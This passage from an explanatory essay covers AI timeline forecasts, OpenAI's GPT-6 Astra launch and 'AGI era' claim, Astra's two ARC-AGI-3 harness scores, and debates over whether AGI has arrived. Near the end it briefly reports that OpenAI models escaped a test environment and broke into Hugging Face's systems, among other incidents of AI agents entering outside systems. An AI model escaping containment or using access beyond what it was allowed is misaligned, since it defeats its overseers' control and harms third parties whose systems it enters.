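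Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of the AI Futures forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030.

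METR's report was the biggest reason for the change. The forecasters calculated that AI was already making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, a result they had given less than a 4% chance even under their most aggressive model. Such a surprise should change a forecast a lot if the measurement is right. But METR said it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were between 1.3 and 3. OpenAI's study, which Mother Jones says contained richer data, found only a small increase on a similar measure.

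The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that timelines should be shorter, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He also thought many people were updating late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how much AI was speeding up their work, and he asked what anyone had expected METR to find. Forecasters who distrusted the companies' own accounts had a reason to wait for an outside team, but they still had to take much of the result on trust because the key data was redacted.

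## GPT-6 Astra and the declared "AGI era," September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at a briefing on the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, that he thought AGI had arrived. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Astra had scored 99.9% or 62.7% on a test of learning unfamiliar games, depending on the software around it, and the organisation that runs the test did not consider Astra AGI. In October, Metaculus forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner than they had in July, but too much happened in between to attribute the change to the model or to Brockman's claim.

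### What the executives said

Brockman's claim sounds firm or tentative depending on which of his statements a journalist reported. Fried (2026) reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified (*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Constantin (2026) quoted him as saying "I think we're there" (*OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

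When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman answered that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, relayed in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). OpenAI's launch materials did not declare AGI either. But Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that the company itself said the model likely marked the onset of AGI, so his readers could easily have mistaken Brockman's personal opinion for an official finding.

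OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* dates the remark to days before the launch. Altman and Brockman could have held the same views about what Astra can do and when machines will do most jobs, and disagreed only about whether the term AGI was worth using.

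The following Monday, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. But Huang had already said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, according to Business Standard, so Astra can't have convinced him. Brockman shared the post and added that people could date the start of the AGI era to Astra, the model before it or the one after, according to Business Today. That leaves open whether AGI arrived with Astra, arrived earlier or has yet to arrive.

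Both men had commercial reasons to encourage belief in AGI. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities* reports that OpenAI trained Astra on 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. More belief in AGI means more demand for such chips. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares while cheaper Chinese models raised doubts about its value, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. OpenAI was also charging two and a half times as much for Astra as for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

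Altman also gains from enthusiasm about Astra, so his dismissal of the term is harder to explain as salesmanship. Dismissing it could still have helped the company, though. When executives played down AGI in 2025, Max Tegmark suspected them of trying to avoid regulation.

### The end of the AGI clause

A few years earlier, declaring AGI could have cost Microsoft a lot of money. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement back to 2019, when OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing power. That made it necessary to decide when AGI had begun. According to a December 2024 report in The Information, a 2023 agreement defined AGI by earning capacity, setting the threshold at systems able to earn the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

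The clause complicated research on measuring AI progress. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wired report that people at OpenAI had debated whether publishing a paper on the subject could make it harder for the company to declare AGI later. Microsoft had considered walking away from the deal over the clause.

Microsoft and OpenAI revised the terms twice within six months, announcing the changes in October 2025 (Microsoft, 2025) and on 27 April 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

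| | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Check on a declaration of AGI | An independent panel of experts | None, because AGI no longer triggers anything |
| Share of revenue OpenAI pays Microsoft | Continues until the panel verifies AGI | Continues through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of technical progress |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Exclusive until AGI, then continues through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |

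Under the October terms, OpenAI had a financial reason to declare AGI, because it could stop sharing revenue once the panel agreed. It also had a reason to be careful, because a rejection by the panel would have been embarrassing. By September 2026, neither reason applied. Brockman could talk about an "AGI era" without having to give anyone evidence, and doing so would not change OpenAI's payments to Microsoft.

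Losing the panel makes a declaration weaker evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that OpenAI has a system that meets her own definition of AGI. With a panel, she thinks there is an 80% chance that the company would declare AGI if it had such a system and a 10% chance if it didn't. A declaration would raise her estimate to 67%. Without a panel, she thinks there is an 80% chance that executives would talk about an "AGI era" if they had AGI and a 60% chance if they only had a good new product. Such talk would raise her estimate to just 25%.

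### One model, two scores

Brockman had some evidence to support his opinion. ARC Prize, which had tested OpenAI's o3 in 2024, had since introduced ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan a way to win. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public before launch, and says that people can solve every game.

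It tested Astra on unpublished games with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and controls, among other things, what the model can remember. The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it writes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. These features preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations so that the model can keep using earlier work.

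ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both sets of scores for each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

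Memory affected Astra's score much more than reasoning effort did. With the adapter and no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9% run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

The lower score supports the view that progress has been very fast but is still incomplete. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 about 30%. Astra doubled Opus 5's score but still fell far short of people, who can solve the whole benchmark.

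The higher score can be read as evidence that Astra has caught up with people. With the adapter, at maximum effort, it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline was the median number of moves among people who finished the level, excluding those who gave up. ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more moves than people even when it could win, and acknowledges that Astra's result contradicts this.

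Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The Next Web acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage made this mistake. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is an eightfold improvement instead of a thirteenfold one. Readers who saw only the wrong comparison would have overestimated a real improvement.

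OpenAI had argued before the launch that the standard harness underestimates its models. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. If Sol's 7.8% score also tripled, it would reach about 23%. This estimate is rough because OpenAI may have used different games, but it suggests that Astra was far ahead of Sol under either condition.

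Letting a model remember its earlier thinking is reasonable, since the people who set the human baseline could remember theirs. The Next Web also reports that any customer can use the features in the adapter. ARC Prize has a good argument for its stricter condition too. It tests every company's model through the same simple interface, and it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Deciding what will matter later and writing it down is a useful skill, and a careful person could probably manage with a notepad.

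A high score with a special harness also had a precedent. In August, Nvidia reported that its own harness had cleared all 183 levels of the 25 public games, as Franzen notes. The Next Web says the harness used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The two results aren't equivalent, because the public games are easier to prepare for than the unpublished ones. Still, if a near-perfect score with a custom harness proves AGI, Claude Opus 5 may have reached it first.

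The published score also changed around the launch, from 98.6% in a draft that OpenAI sent to journalists to 99.9% on the live page. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6% is Astra's score at maximum effort and 99.9% is its score at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the best of the six results. Fortune found that OpenAI had altered five other figures after publication, including a rate of false statements that went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy called this "benchmaxxing", or repeating tests under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI replied that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch because the model, the harness and the grading are still changing.

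### Why ARC Prize didn't call it AGI

ARC Prize called Astra's performance a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do, but its co-founder, Mike Knoop, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The group defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra learned several small games efficiently. Those games have fixed rules and definite goals, so success in them doesn't show that a model could learn to run a clinic or settle a dispute between colleagues.

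ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not raise its standard in response to Astra's result, though its position could look like the AI effect that appeared after the chess and Go matches. Its reason has changed, however. In 2024 it said o3 wasn't AGI because the model failed some very easy tasks, whereas with Astra it mainly points to what the test leaves out.

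Tests of office work are more relevant to OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step business tasks, compared with 18.1% for Sol. On Agents' Last Exam, which uses complex professional tasks in real software, Astra scored 59.3%, up from 53.6%. These are clear improvements, but completing about two-fifths of the tasks on AutomationBench would not amount to outperforming human workers. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* reports that OpenAI left out one of its own benchmarks of economic work.

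Independent results were mixed. The testing firm Artificial Analysis at first gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same as Sol and five points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra also did worse than Sol on the firm's version of a test covering tasks from 44 occupations. According to The Next Web, the drop was about 80 Elo points, which means the stronger model would win about 61% of direct comparisons. Astra gained about as much on another test, which covers long knowledge-work projects.

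The flat index score did not settle the matter either. Artificial Analysis soon rebuilt the index with harder tasks, and Tom's Hardware later described Astra as about as smart as Fable 5.1 on the firm's tests. Journalists could cite real results to present Astra as an ordinary upgrade, using the first index, or as the start of a new era, using the games.

### Whether AGI had already arrived

The best case that AGI exists was made seven months before Astra launched. In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics. They concluded that the language models of the time were already AGI by reasonable standards.

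Erika Johnson sets out their argument in an article for the University of California San Diego. They look for breadth (abilities in many fields) and depth (strong performance in each). They drop requirements that people don't meet themselves, such as knowing everything or being able to do every kind of mental work. They also don't require a machine to think the way people do or be cleverer than them.

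They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest includes basic literacy and ordinary conversation. In a March 2025 study, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time. The second tier requires expert work, such as solving olympiad problems at gold-medal level and doctoral problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. They think AI has reached the first two tiers, and point out that few people ever reach the third.

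Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes some of their replies to critics. People judge each other's intelligence from words and actions, without looking inside anyone's head, so the same evidence should count for machines. Models need far more examples than children do, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took one. Models mostly wait for instructions, but an oracle that speaks only when asked could still be intelligent.

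In a comment on the post, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that behaviour isn't enough to show intelligence. An enormous table listing a good answer to every possible question could produce a perfect conversation, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. He argues that we credit other people with intelligence partly because we know they are built like us, and that ignoring how machines differ from us would mean discarding evidence. This is a serious objection to calling a machine intelligent, but it matters less for timelines, because an employer choosing between a person and a machine cares whether the work is good, even if philosophers doubt that the machine understands it.

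Another commenter, Daniel Story, found a problem that affects timelines more. Chen and colleagues begin by describing AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. When critics mention tasks that involve controlling a body, Chen and colleagues reply that requiring these is biased towards humans, even though their own description is based on what humans can do. A forecaster who includes physical skills, as Metaculus does with its model car, can accept everything they say about language models and still expect AGI to be years away.

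Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 does somewhat weaken one of the objections. Will Conner, also commenting on the post, suggested that general intelligence requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations, and complained that Chen and colleagues dismissed the idea too quickly. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small version of this ability, because players have to work out the goal themselves, but finding the goal of a puzzle is much easier than deciding what a company should do next.

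Anyone persuaded by Chen and colleagues has to date AGI to February 2026 or earlier, so they can't credit Astra with bringing it about. They also have no new reason to change their other forecasts, such as when machines will be able to do every job.

Gary Marcus, who had also criticised Microsoft's paper on GPT-4, objected that Huang's announcement contained "no evidence and no definitions" and felt like an attempt to settle a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Marcus proposed his own ten-point definition and said that Astra met only one or two points. Other researchers could dispute his list, but they could also check Astra against it, which they can't do with Huang's announcement.

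OpenAI defines AGI in its Charter and has also described it as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". Neither definition is easy to apply. Speaking to Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist at the University of Sydney, asked which humans OpenAI meant, what the AI had to be better at, and which tools the AI could use. The two ARC-AGI-3 scores show why the question about tools matters.

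Toby Walsh, who ran the 2017 survey of AI and robotics experts, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things an eight-year-old could do that Astra couldn't. Chen and colleagues could answer that such gaps don't rule out general intelligence, since people have it even though they can't control eight arms independently as an octopus can. Walsh's stricter standard requires a machine to match every human mental ability, so he and they could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived.

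### Forecasts on either side of the launch

Metaculus forecasters moved both of their median dates earlier between July and October.

| Metaculus question | July 2026 | October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | August 2028 | September 2027 | About 1 year earlier |
| First general AI system | October 2032 | November 2030 | About 2 years earlier |

In less than three months, the expected wait for weakly general AI fell by more than half, from about 25 months to 11. For the harder question, it fell by about a third, from just over six years to just over four. The forecast date for the harder question moved earlier by almost as much as it had moved later during all of 2025.

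The easier question includes learning to play *Montezuma's Revenge*, which looks more achievable now that Astra can work out unfamiliar games in few moves and, as Tom's Hardware reports, finish the puzzle game *Portal* in a few hours. It is less clear why Astra should bring the model car task closer, although forecasters may have expected better models to speed up research on robots.

But the announcement was only one part of a season of news that fell between the readings. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This was one of several incidents in which AI agents got into outside systems. OpenAI had also warned before the launch that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities, so forecasters knew something about the model weeks before they heard the slogan. Fried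 points out that Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their own models in the week of the launch.

On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down, and other executives supported him. OpenAI later abandoned its plan to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. This news could lead people to expect AGI sooner if they think executives are frightened by what they have seen in their laboratories, or later if they expect those executives to pause training. New members may also have joined Metaculus because of the publicity. The two readings therefore don't show that Astra changed anyone's timeline, let alone that Brockman's words did.

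OpenAI's staggered release offers a better test. On 3 September only a limited group of organisations got access, and paying ChatGPT users had to wait several days. Until then, most people could read the scores and the slogan but couldn't try Astra. Huang's post on Monday added a famous person's opinion but no new results. A researcher could use Metaculus' daily record to check whether forecasts moved on the day of the launch, after Huang's post, or only once people had used the model. This still would not separate the effect of the slogan from that of the test scores, because both came out on the same day.

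Forecasters who explain their reasons can help show whether a declaration of AGI changed their forecasts. The AI Futures team, for instance, revised its forecast in November mainly because of METR's study, so a forecast can change a great deal in the months after a declaration for other reasons.

The Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey provides a baseline for specialists less focused on AI companies. If the same panel later answers the same question with a date much earlier than 2050, a change in definition won't explain the shift, but it will be hard to separate the effect of the declaration from that of the autumn's other events.

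To measure changes in public expectations, polls would need to ask when people think AGI will arrive, not just the usual questions about whether AI is dangerous or moving too fast. People can become more worried without changing their dates, and in Menon and Zhang's experiment even telling them a date had little effect on their expectations. After September 2026, a poll about dates also needs to let people answer that AGI is already here. Otherwise, people who believe Brockman may give no date, and the average of the remaining answers could move later even as more people come to think that AGI has arrived.
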